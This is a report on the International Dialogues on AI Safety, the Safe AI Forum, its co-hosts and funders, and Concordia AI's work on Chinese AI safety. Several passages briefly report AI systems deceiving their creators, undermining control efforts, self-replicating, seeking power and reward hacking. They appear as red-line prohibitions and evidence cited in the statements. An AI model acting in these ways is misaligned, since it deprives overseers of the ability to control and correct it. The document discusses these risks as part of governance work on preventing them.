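# The International Dialogues on AI Safety and Related China–West AI Safety Organizations

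## What are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and who runs them?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior computer scientists and governance scholars from China, North America, Europe and a few other places discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They sign a joint text, called a consensus statement, on what governments and developers should do about it. Four professors convened the first meeting in October 2023. Four more meetings have followed, the latest in London in April 2026. A US non-profit, the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), organizes the meetings. Participants do not negotiate on anyone's behalf, and the statements are not binding on governments or companies.

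Diplomats call talks of this kind Track II dialogue, in which people discuss matters of state without officially representing their governments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) use an older definition, "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They add that participants may have close contacts in government, as long as everyone understands that they speak in a personal capacity. Track I is the official channel. One example is the discussion of AI during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #82* (2026). In Track 1.5, serving officials join outside experts but take part unofficially.

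IDAIS is mostly Track II, but its list of Venice signatories includes Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government agency. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government, on average, than American ones. They thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say and change how others interpreted it.

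Two more terms recur in the statements. A red line is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never have or show, whoever builds it and whatever the expected benefit. One example is the ability to self-replicate without human involvement. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body charged with reducing risks from AI, whatever its official name. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), governments said they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety, which is the sort of work these institutes do. IDAIS has no such public mandate, and instead brings people together and publishes what they agree on.

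### Five meetings

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the first dialogue at Bletchley. The IDAIS website dates the meeting to 31 October, but that is the day the press release came out. The release, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dates the meeting to earlier that month.

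Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement. They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. They asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety. They also proposed red lines, and any system that crossed one would have to go offline immediately, along with all its copies.

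| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners | Main demand of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Ditchley Foundation | Registration and audits of the most capable models; immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | No AI that autonomously replicates or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
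| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a "global public good": emergency agreements, proof of safety before deployment, research on verification |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety assurance from developers; red lines that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| IDAIS-London | 17–19 April 2026 | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

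The middle three statements build on one another. The Beijing statement contains the list of prohibitions. It was signed by 24 experts, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI. In Venice, the participants turned to enforcement. They proposed that national AI safety authorities meet and commit to model registration, incident reporting, "tripwires" (warning thresholds that set off a response) and contingency plans. Developers would have to present a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) before deploying any model above a set capability level, and independent auditors would check it. According to AGORA's summary, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), the signatories also called on states to encourage AI safety institutes.

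The remaining Venice proposal, on verification, may matter most for rivals, because a prohibition does little between two states if neither can tell whether the other keeps it. The participants therefore wanted research into ways for states to check the safety claims of developers and of each other, funded by many governments and philanthropists so that no single funder could steer the results. In Shanghai, ten months later, they asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification because of growing evidence that existing AI systems could, and sometimes did, deceive their creators and undermine efforts to control them.

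The London statement shifted the main concern from AI that escapes human control to people who use AI to cause harm. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The signatories forecast that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to fix these in a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises alone. They also proposed giving verified defenders early access to new models so that they could repair weaknesses first. For biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to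 coordinate. The text does not use the term "red line" and mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

There had been five dialogues as of June 2026, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a news item from Tsinghua IIIS, where Yao is dean. Nobody appears to have held or announced a sixth since.

### From closed discussion to an audience with officials

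A typical meeting starts with discussion behind closed doors. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day discussing their research agendas and possible forms of regulation, and agreed on a text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, the participants drafted their statement in the first half of the event, then presented it to a group of policy experts that included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who also signed it. In Shanghai, the audience again consisted of senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Neither the Oxford press release nor the two Tsinghua accounts of London mention such a session, though the Oxford group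 released its text just in time for the British summit.

By FAR.AI's account, the officials came after the scientists had finished the statement, so their attendance shows only that they were willing to hear it. A news report reposted on Slashdot as *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* took their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement of the Beijing forum and its outcomes, which is more than this order of events supports. The only report of the officials' enthusiasm comes from the hosts. After Venice, Ya-Qin Zhang made a stronger claim, quoted in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as references for policies and regulations. Zhang is a convenor of the dialogues, and he did not name any of these policies or regulations.

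### The Safe AI Forum and its funders

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does research on AI safety, organized and facilitated the first meeting, as it reported in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). After the meeting, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop it, founded SAIF in late 2023 to continue the series. SAIF began as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and administers money for a venture that does not yet have charitable status.

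FAR.AI announced the separation on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It wrote that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that the handover began once SAIF had obtained its own status as a US charity. Another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024. Both dates can be right if the move took several months, and a donor's record from 2024 already names SAIF's own legal entity as the recipient of a gift. The separation is incomplete in one respect, because Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. He and Heide had both signed the first three IDAIS statements.

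Besides the dialogues, the Safe AI Forum researches AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. It also keeps in touch with its Chinese contacts between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar with Yao and others.

Three funders have published their gifts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024, according to the list kept by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, which seeks out recipients instead of taking applications. The Packard Foundation's grant page, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both for the dialogues. The largest sum came from Good Ventures, a US foundation whose website lists two undated grants totalling $1,167,513. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended these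 for SAIF's work on AI policy in general. The published gifts total about $2.1 million, all from Western philanthropy. SAIF's full income may be larger.

IDAIS states that SAIF accepts no money from corporate AI labs, but people who work at AI companies have signed IDAIS statements. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice.

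### What the designers hoped for and feared

The report by Guest, Aird and Heide came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement. Heide was an organizer of the Oxford meeting and its press contact, so the report is best read as a statement of intent from people close to the project rather than an outside assessment. The three authors wrote that they had limited experience with such dialogues, and they drew their advice from handbooks on Track II, past events and their own judgment.

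They hoped the meetings would help influential people in AI in each country understand the dangers better and make better decisions. They also hoped the meetings would be a step toward deeper cooperation, such as a treaty, which requires some trust to begin with. They expected most of the influence to come from private conversations, as participants went home and spoke to their own institutions. A public statement had the narrower purpose of showing each side that the other's experts were worried too, which would give it less reason to skip safety measures on the assumption that its rival would skip them.

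Their main precedent was the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms. Historians credit Pugwash with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Guest and colleagues were cautious about the comparison, since Chinese scientists had played little part in Pugwash and lessons from decades ago may no longer hold. They also advised seeking non-partisan funders, because Pugwash had lost credibility in the United States by taking much of its money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

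The report describes three ways a dialogue could do harm. One is that talk of catastrophe might mainly convince participants that AI will be powerful, which would make them keener to build it first. The authors had repeatedly seen people react this way, though they offered only anecdotes. They advised against dwelling on military uses such as cyberattacks, because national security encourages each side to see the other's gain as its own loss. Cyberattacks still became the main topic in London. The participants may have avoided the problem by limiting their statement to non-state actors, since neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a criminal group that can shut down hospitals.

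A dialogue could also harm the people who attend. Observers might accuse them of consorting with an adversary, or officials might suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission, and AI safety would lose some of its best-placed advocates. Guest and colleagues recommended inviting participants from third countries so that the event would look less like a meeting of two rivals. IDAIS has done so, and its signatories include people from Canada, Singapore and Ireland.

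The last danger was that researchers would give away technical know-how, which could speed up AI development or spread it to more actors. The authors thought this risk was small, because anyone who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and American and Chinese participants have reason to be careful around each other. They still suggested that organizers consider leaving out people who work at the frontier of AI development. IDAIS has invited some of them anyway, presumably because it most wants to reach their companies.

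The advice on location was to find neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. None of the five meetings has taken place in either country. Two were in England, one was in Italy, and two were in China, where SAIF partnered with Chinese research institutes.

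## What did BAAI, the Berggruen Institute and the other co-hosts contribute?

SAIF has worked with a new partner or pair of partners on every meeting it has organized. It has published little about how they divided the work. The press releases for Beijing and Venice name the partner and venue, but not who paid, who chose the guests or who persuaded officials to come.

The lists of signatories are a better guide. IDAIS (2025) gives an affiliation for nearly everyone who signed any of the first four statements, so readers can see when people from each co-host took part.

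| Co-host | Meeting it co-hosted | Signed in Oxford | Signed in Beijing | Signed in Venice | Signed in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Beijing | Zhang Hongjiang | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan | – |
| Berggruen Institute | Venice | – | – | Dawn Nakagawa | – |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai | Andrew Yao | Andrew Yao | Andrew Yao, He Tianxing | Andrew Yao, He Tianxing, Xu Wei |
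| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | – | – | Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | London | – | Robert Trager | Robert Trager | Robert Trager |

The table lists some people under affiliations they took up after the meeting. Gillian Hadfield, for instance, appears under Johns Hopkins University for the Beijing meeting, when she was still at Toronto. With that caveat, the table suggests that SAIF finds its hosts through people who have signed earlier statements. Every co-host except the Berggruen Institute had someone sign a statement before it co-hosted a meeting.

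The first meeting took place before SAIF existed. One of its partners, the research centre CHAI, had even closer ties to the dialogues because Stuart Russell founded it. Nobody signed on behalf of another partner, the Ditchley Foundation.

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI is a state-backed research institute in Haidian, Beijing's university district. It builds large AI models and tests models for safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists it among several Chinese institutions whose tests range from conventional concerns, such as output the government considers harmful to China's image, to catastrophic ones, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. The paper adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on testing, and it belongs to CnAISDA, the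 network that presents itself as China's counterpart to an AISI.

BAAI gave the Beijing meeting its name and its people, but it is unclear what else it contributed. The venue was a hotel, the Aman Summer Palace, not BAAI's own premises. FAR.AI's report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes the second day's session with senior officials without mentioning who invited them. BAAI is the obvious candidate, because government leaders also attend its own events. But the group included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, and either of them could have invited the officials.

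The partnership with BAAI may have helped bring in people from Chinese industry. Nobody signed in Oxford as an employee of a Chinese company, but four business people signed in Beijing: the two from Zhipu and ByteDance, Tian Tian of the AI company RealAI, and the investor Edward Tian of China Broadband Capital. However, a meeting in Beijing would have been easier for them to attend whoever the partner was, so BAAI may not deserve the credit.

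Of the three BAAI signatories, Zhang Hongjiang is the institute's founding chairman, Huang Tiejun was its chairman at the time and Wang Zhongyuan is its director. Their signatures differ in significance from those of university professors because they run an organization that trains models. If a government adopted the Beijing red lines, BAAI would have to follow them in its own work.

### A meeting place of its own

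BAAI was bringing Chinese and Western researchers together well before IDAIS. It holds an annual AI conference, which had its sixth edition in June 2024 (LF AI & Data, 2024). More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in the 2023 edition, some online, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening. The foreign speakers included Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

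On 10 June 2023, that conference held a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated it, according to its own *AI Safety in China #1*. Altman called for global cooperation with China on AI risks, including contributions from Chinese alignment researchers. Huang Tiejun, who signed the Beijing red lines nine months later, spoke about how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. He argued that the discussion has to stay open because so little is known about building safe AI.

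Russell and Yao, two of the four future IDAIS convenors, also spoke publicly at the BAAI forum about how AI could reflect everyone's interests and how countries could cooperate before a race to build human-level AI began. The conversation took place four months before the first IDAIS meeting, though the organizers do not trace the dialogues back to it.

It is unclear whether Concordia AI helped run the safety sessions in later years. Its review of the following year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), lists a Concordia AI forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai but mentions no role at BAAI's conference.

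At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the chief executives of four leading Chinese start-ups gave their views on safety. The head of Baichuan Intelligence compared human-level AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot AI raised the possibility that a model might have intentions of its own. Zhipu's chief executive, who had signed the IDAIS red lines three months earlier, pointed to the safety commitments his company had made at the Seoul summit in May. The head of ModelBest was more concerned with what happens when companies put models into robots and consumer devices.

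A panel at the same conference may have mattered more. Several Chinese panelists responded to comments by Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, with enthusiasm for a possible Chinese AISI. Singer and colleagues describe this as the first indication that China might set one up, and CnAISDA debuted eight months later. The panel is good evidence that Chinese experts liked the idea, but weaker evidence that it came from Tegmark, because Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in November 2023 and some Chinese experts had wanted a counterpart since then.

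Hundreds of people, including executives, can hear a speech at the conference, and nobody has to agree on anything. At IDAIS, a few dozen people meet in private and then sign a joint statement.

### BAAI on the US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Department of Commerce added BAAI to its Entity List, which covers organizations it considers a risk to American national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), gives a single set of reasons for listing both BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company with an office on the same floor. According to the bureau, the two had acquired or tried to acquire American products in support of China's military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The bureau did not publish evidence or say which of the two had done what,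 and none of its reasons concerned BAAI's safety work.

Sending BAAI an item covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. The requirement also covers certain products made outside the United States. It does not forbid Americans from meeting BAAI's staff or signing a statement with them. A US charity such as SAIF might still become more careful, because export rules can also cover unpublished technical knowledge.

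BAAI criticized the decision and asked the bureau to reverse it, describing AI as a shared resource for humanity, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). A committee of officials from several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, can add an organization to the Entity List by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

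Four months after the listing, nobody from BAAI signed the Shanghai statement. The two may be connected, and Zhipu seems to fit the same pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had listed Zhipu in January. The company's chief executive had signed in Beijing and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, in Venice, but no one from Zhipu signed in Shanghai.

But other regular signatories are also missing from the Shanghai list. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice but not in Shanghai, and US export controls can hardly explain the change. A new city and new hosts would have changed the guest list anyway. A missing name also doesn't prove that someone stayed away, since Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting his institution co-hosted and is not among the signatories. Singer and colleagues had suggested in June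 2025 that the listing could make contact with CnAISDA's members harder, but BAAI's absence in July is too ambiguous to confirm that forecast.

### The Berggruen Institute

The Berggruen Institute is a Los Angeles think tank that works on philosophy and governance and does not build AI. Its best-documented contribution to IDAIS-Venice was the venue, the Casa dei Tre Oci, which it owns. Its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the meeting's statement.

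FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* lists "former heads of state" among the guests who heard the statement. Mary Robinson is the only former head of state named there or in Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). Neither account credits the Berggruen Institute with inviting these guests, although an institute devoted to governance would be well placed to do so.

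The Venice meeting had more signatories from policy than earlier meetings did. They included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. Their backgrounds suited a meeting about enforcement, but the organizers may have chosen the topic before the host.

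In 2018 the Berggruen Institute opened a research centre with Peking University, where Chinese philosophers and scientists discuss subjects such as AI. This may have made the institute a comfortable host for the Chinese participants, but the published accounts of the Venice meeting do not mention the centre.

The institute's other clear contribution was publicity. Its magazine, Noema, printed the three main recommendations in full, with an essay by Nathan Gardels, the magazine's editor and a co-founder of the institute. The full text included details that a press release would leave out, such as the proposal that countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global safety standards, and the target of eventually spending a third of the world's AI research and development budget on safety and verification research.

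Like Guest and colleagues, Gardels compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, but with less caution. He traced Pugwash back to a manifesto that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955, and credited it with a part in further agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He also argued that in both nuclear technology and AI, the scientists who made the early discoveries came to fear what others would do with them. In his view, billions of dollars and worries about national security have since put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct this.

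Gardels, who was writing in the host's own magazine, applies the word "disinterested" too broadly. It fits Hinton, who is retired, and most of the university professors, but not all the Venice signatories, who included Tang Jie of Zhipu, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and two leaders of BAAI. Their signatures may make the statement more useful, since they show that some people inside the companies and laboratories concerned accept the case for outside control, but they carry a different kind of authority from the one Gardels describes.

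The two hosts of 2024 differed because of the work they do. BAAI can change how it trains and tests its own models, and it knows the Chinese companies that would have to do the same. That work also gives it an interest in where the red lines fall, and the US government came to regard it as a military supplier. The Berggruen Institute has no models to protect, and neither side has much reason to suspect it. It can provide a venue and publish arguments, but it cannot carry out any of the technical measures the statement calls for.

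### Shanghai and Oxford

Andrew Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so in 2025 one of the convenors also led one of the host organizations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* classes the institute, like BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a state-backed lab. It has close ties to Tsinghua University, where Yao also runs an institute. The other two people who signed for Qi Zhi, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, hold posts in that Tsinghua institute. Earlier in 2025, Qi Zhi had helped host CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

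Shanghai AI Laboratory has the larger role in Chinese safety testing, and it also works with Concordia AI. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argued at the 2024 World AI Conference that AI capabilities and safety should advance together. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the statement in Shanghai.

There is no record of what the two institutes did for the meeting apart from sending people. The timing probably helped at least as much as they did. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the dialogue took place on the sidelines of the 2025 World AI Conference. Many of the officials and executives the scientists wanted to meet had reason to be in the city then.

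The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting, is a research group at the University of Oxford. Its subjects overlap with the Venice proposals. Its *International AI Governance* lists work on the network of AI safety institutes and on how countries could verify that others keep an AI agreement. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*, people affiliated with the group hold senior roles at the European Union's AI Office and Britain's AISI.

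The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also had experience organizing such events. On 25 July 2025, the last day of IDAIS-Shanghai, it held a workshop in Shanghai with Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment (*AIGI Autumn Newsletter*, 2025). Its director, Robert Trager, had signed three IDAIS statements by then. Tsinghua IIIS names the initiative as a co-host in London but does not describe what it did there.

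### The price of a new host

Changing partners probably helps SAIF mainly by keeping it independent. No institution can treat the dialogues as its own, and the series can continue if one host runs into trouble. After the US government listed BAAI, SAIF could still hold its next meeting in China with two other institutes. Each host also brings in people SAIF might not otherwise reach, such as the Chinese executives in Beijing or the readers of a philosophy magazine.

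The co-hosts' short involvement weakens continuity between the dialogues. Three people from BAAI signed in Beijing, two in Venice and none in Shanghai, and the Berggruen Institute's only signature is from the meeting it hosted. Among the scientists and scholars, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Hadfield signed all of the first four statements, but most people signed only one or two. Those who signed the Beijing red lines are not obliged to return and report whether their institutions have observed them, and a host whose role ends after three days has little reason to ask them to.

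## How do Concordia AI and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue differ from IDAIS?

IDAIS brings eminent scientists together for a few days and publishes the statements they agree to sign. Concordia AI has its own staff, who work all year studying China's AI safety efforts, explaining them to foreigners and helping Chinese laboratories think about risk. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a series of meetings like IDAIS, but about military AI. Most of the participants come from foreign policy and defence, and they publish essays and glossaries instead of signed statements.

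### How independent is Concordia AI?

Brian Tse, a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan, founded and runs Concordia AI, a certified social enterprise (a business with a social purpose). It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, his profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization.

Most public information about Concordia AI's funding comes from the organization itself. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) states that no government or political group funds Concordia AI, and that it had received consulting fees, unrelated to the report, from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The report does not name the companies, so readers cannot tell whether any of the AI developers Concordia AI writes about have paid it.

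Concordia AI can refuse government money and still depend on the Chinese government's goodwill. Tse advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai and serves as an expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. He also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. These posts give Concordia AI access that a foreign group would struggle to get, and it could presumably lose them if it angered officials.

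Its 2024 report is still fairly blunt. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that three Chinese developers, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek, had described their safety measures but appeared to have done little about the most serious risks. They could not verify a claim by Ant Group, a financial technology company, that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. They also wrote that China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, with no apparent focus on risks from the most advanced systems. The report leaves out autonomous weapons, though, which are probably the hardest subject for a Beijing organization to write about freely.

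Tse was more flattering about Chinese policy in a 2025 article for Time magazine, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* His evidence included the safety assessments that regulators require before companies release generative AI, and their removal of more than 3,500 products that broke the rules. Concordia AI itself had reported a year earlier, however, that the national standard behind such assessments was mostly about the content that models produce. The standard mentioned dangers such as self-replication and biological weapons but set no concrete measures against them. The removals show that Beijing can make AI companies obey, but they are weak evidence that it is guarding against a catastrophe. Tse gave more relevant evidence when he reported that Chinese researchers had more than doubled their output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI within a year.

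A similar group has contrasted its location with Concordia AI's. On Manifund, a website where projects seek donors, it argued that being based in Singapore made it independent of both the American and Chinese governments. This was a sales pitch from a possible rival, and Concordia AI also has an office in Singapore.

### Work between the meetings

The report on China is Concordia AI's best-known product. The first edition came out in October 2023, and Tse gave it to other guests at the Bletchley summit. New editions followed in May 2024 and July 2026, and Concordia AI has also written about AI safety in Singapore. For the 2024 edition, its staff collected papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of large models and of AI for science. They found nearly 15 a month over the previous half-year, compared with 6 a month in the seven months before that. They then looked at the last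 two or three authors of each paper, who usually guide the research, and counted a group as important if one of its members had been in those positions on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified. They judged quality by prizes and citation rankings, which they admitted were incomplete and out of date.

Foreigners can check this kind of count. An IDAIS statement can show them that some prominent Chinese scientists are worried, but not how many people in China work on the problem or where. Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organizations on the report, including Google DeepMind and Brookings.

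Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, serves the same purpose in shorter installments. It had over 700 subscribers in May 2024, including people in governments and AI companies. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Concordia AI collected the views Chinese experts had published around the trip. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, thought that talk of an "AI race" was deeply misleading. The newsletter has become less frequent. It first came out every two weeks, and the issue for early 2025 was late because the staff were busy with the Paris summit and other research.

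Concordia AI also holds its own meetings. On 3 December 2024 it ran a closed workshop in Singapore on safety testing with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean AI testing body. More than 20 specialists from over six countries took part, according to Concordia AI. They thought it was too early for formal testing standards and preferred that countries build open sets of tests together. They discussed giving only vetted users access to models with sensitive biological knowledge, but did not reach a consensus on how to restrict such knowledge without holding back useful research. They also warned that companies will stop reporting accidents if regulators punish them too harshly for doing so.

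Concordia AI's summary of the workshop does not attribute views to named people, and it includes a warning not to assume that everyone endorsed all of it. This probably made it easier to explore half-formed ideas, but it also means a minister cannot cite the summary as something that Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao both accept. A minister can cite an IDAIS statement that way, because IDAIS participants argue over the text until they are willing to sign it.

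Tse used this at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited. He told the ministers' session that countries should agree on red lines, test continuously for signs that a model is approaching one, and decide in advance what to do if it does. According to Concordia AI, he cited the red lines from IDAIS-Beijing two months earlier as a model for the first step. He had not signed them himself. He then described which Chinese institutions were already testing for such dangers, information the IDAIS statement could not provide. They were a government-affiliated think tank, two state-funded laboratories and several university groups.

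Concordia AI has worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory since at least December 2023. That month, at a forum in Hong Kong, it released a draft report on good safety practices for developers of advanced AI, written with the laboratory and two Tsinghua institutes, according to Concordia AI (2023). Concordia AI and the laboratory later produced a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. In May 2024, Concordia AI's Zhou, Ng and Tse criticized the laboratory for claiming to have reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, without showing how it measured this.

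In 2025 Concordia AI began monitoring models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a second version of which appeared in July 2026. The platform covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and tracks four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, developers' assessments of their own models are not standardized, and one-off tests by outsiders miss changes over time. The four risks overlap heavily with the Beijing red lines, so regular monitoring could show whether models are getting closer to those lines. Neither Concordia AI nor IDAIS has the power to stop a developer whose model is getting closer.

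On Concordia AI's most recent prominent trip, to the United States, a delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 on China's approach to AI safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia AI's international work, said the American researchers were especially interested in whether China would consider slowing down advanced AI if the United States did the same. Concordia AI cannot answer for Beijing, but its staff follow Chinese policy and research every week, so they can make a better-informed guess than most visitors and return with an update when the answer changes.

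### Who knows whom

Tse signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai in July 2025. His name does not appear on the three earlier statements on FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, although he had been working on the same questions throughout. Concordia AI and SAIF have older links, mostly through GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

| Person | Organization | GovAI | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
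|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Tse | Concordia AI | Policy affiliate by December 2023; still listed in 2026 | Co-author of a 2026 paper |
| Fynn Heide | SAIF | Former research scholar | – |
| Saad Siddiqui | SAIF | Former Winter Fellow | Affiliate in April 2025 |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Concordia AI | – | Research affiliate, probably around 2024 |

Only Tse still holds a post at GovAI. The earliest dated record of it is SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a contributor's page for a Singapore conference on AI. Heide studied Chinese AI progress and policy at GovAI before he ran SAIF, according to *Fynn Heide*. Siddiqui also left GovAI before he joined SAIF. As a fellow there, he looked for areas where China and the West could cooperate on AI safety, according to SCAI's *Saad Siddiqui* (2025). None of these biographies gives the dates of Heide's or Siddiqui's time at GovAI, so it is unclear whether either overlapped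 with Tse.

The dates are unclear at Oxford too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng* is undated, but it lists the job title Ng held at Concordia AI in May 2024. Ng had also been a research fellow at another Oxford centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, before working at Peking University. Tse's link to the Oxford Martin group is weaker. He and the group's director, Robert Trager, co-wrote a paper (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), but it has 29 authors, some of whom may hardly know each other.

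Few people outside China work on Chinese AI safety, and a handful of institutions employ or host most of those who write about it in English. Given their careers, the staff of SAIF and Concordia AI probably know each other and have read much of the same research. But GovAI does not run either organization, and a past fellowship there does not give GovAI a say in either organization's current work.

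### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

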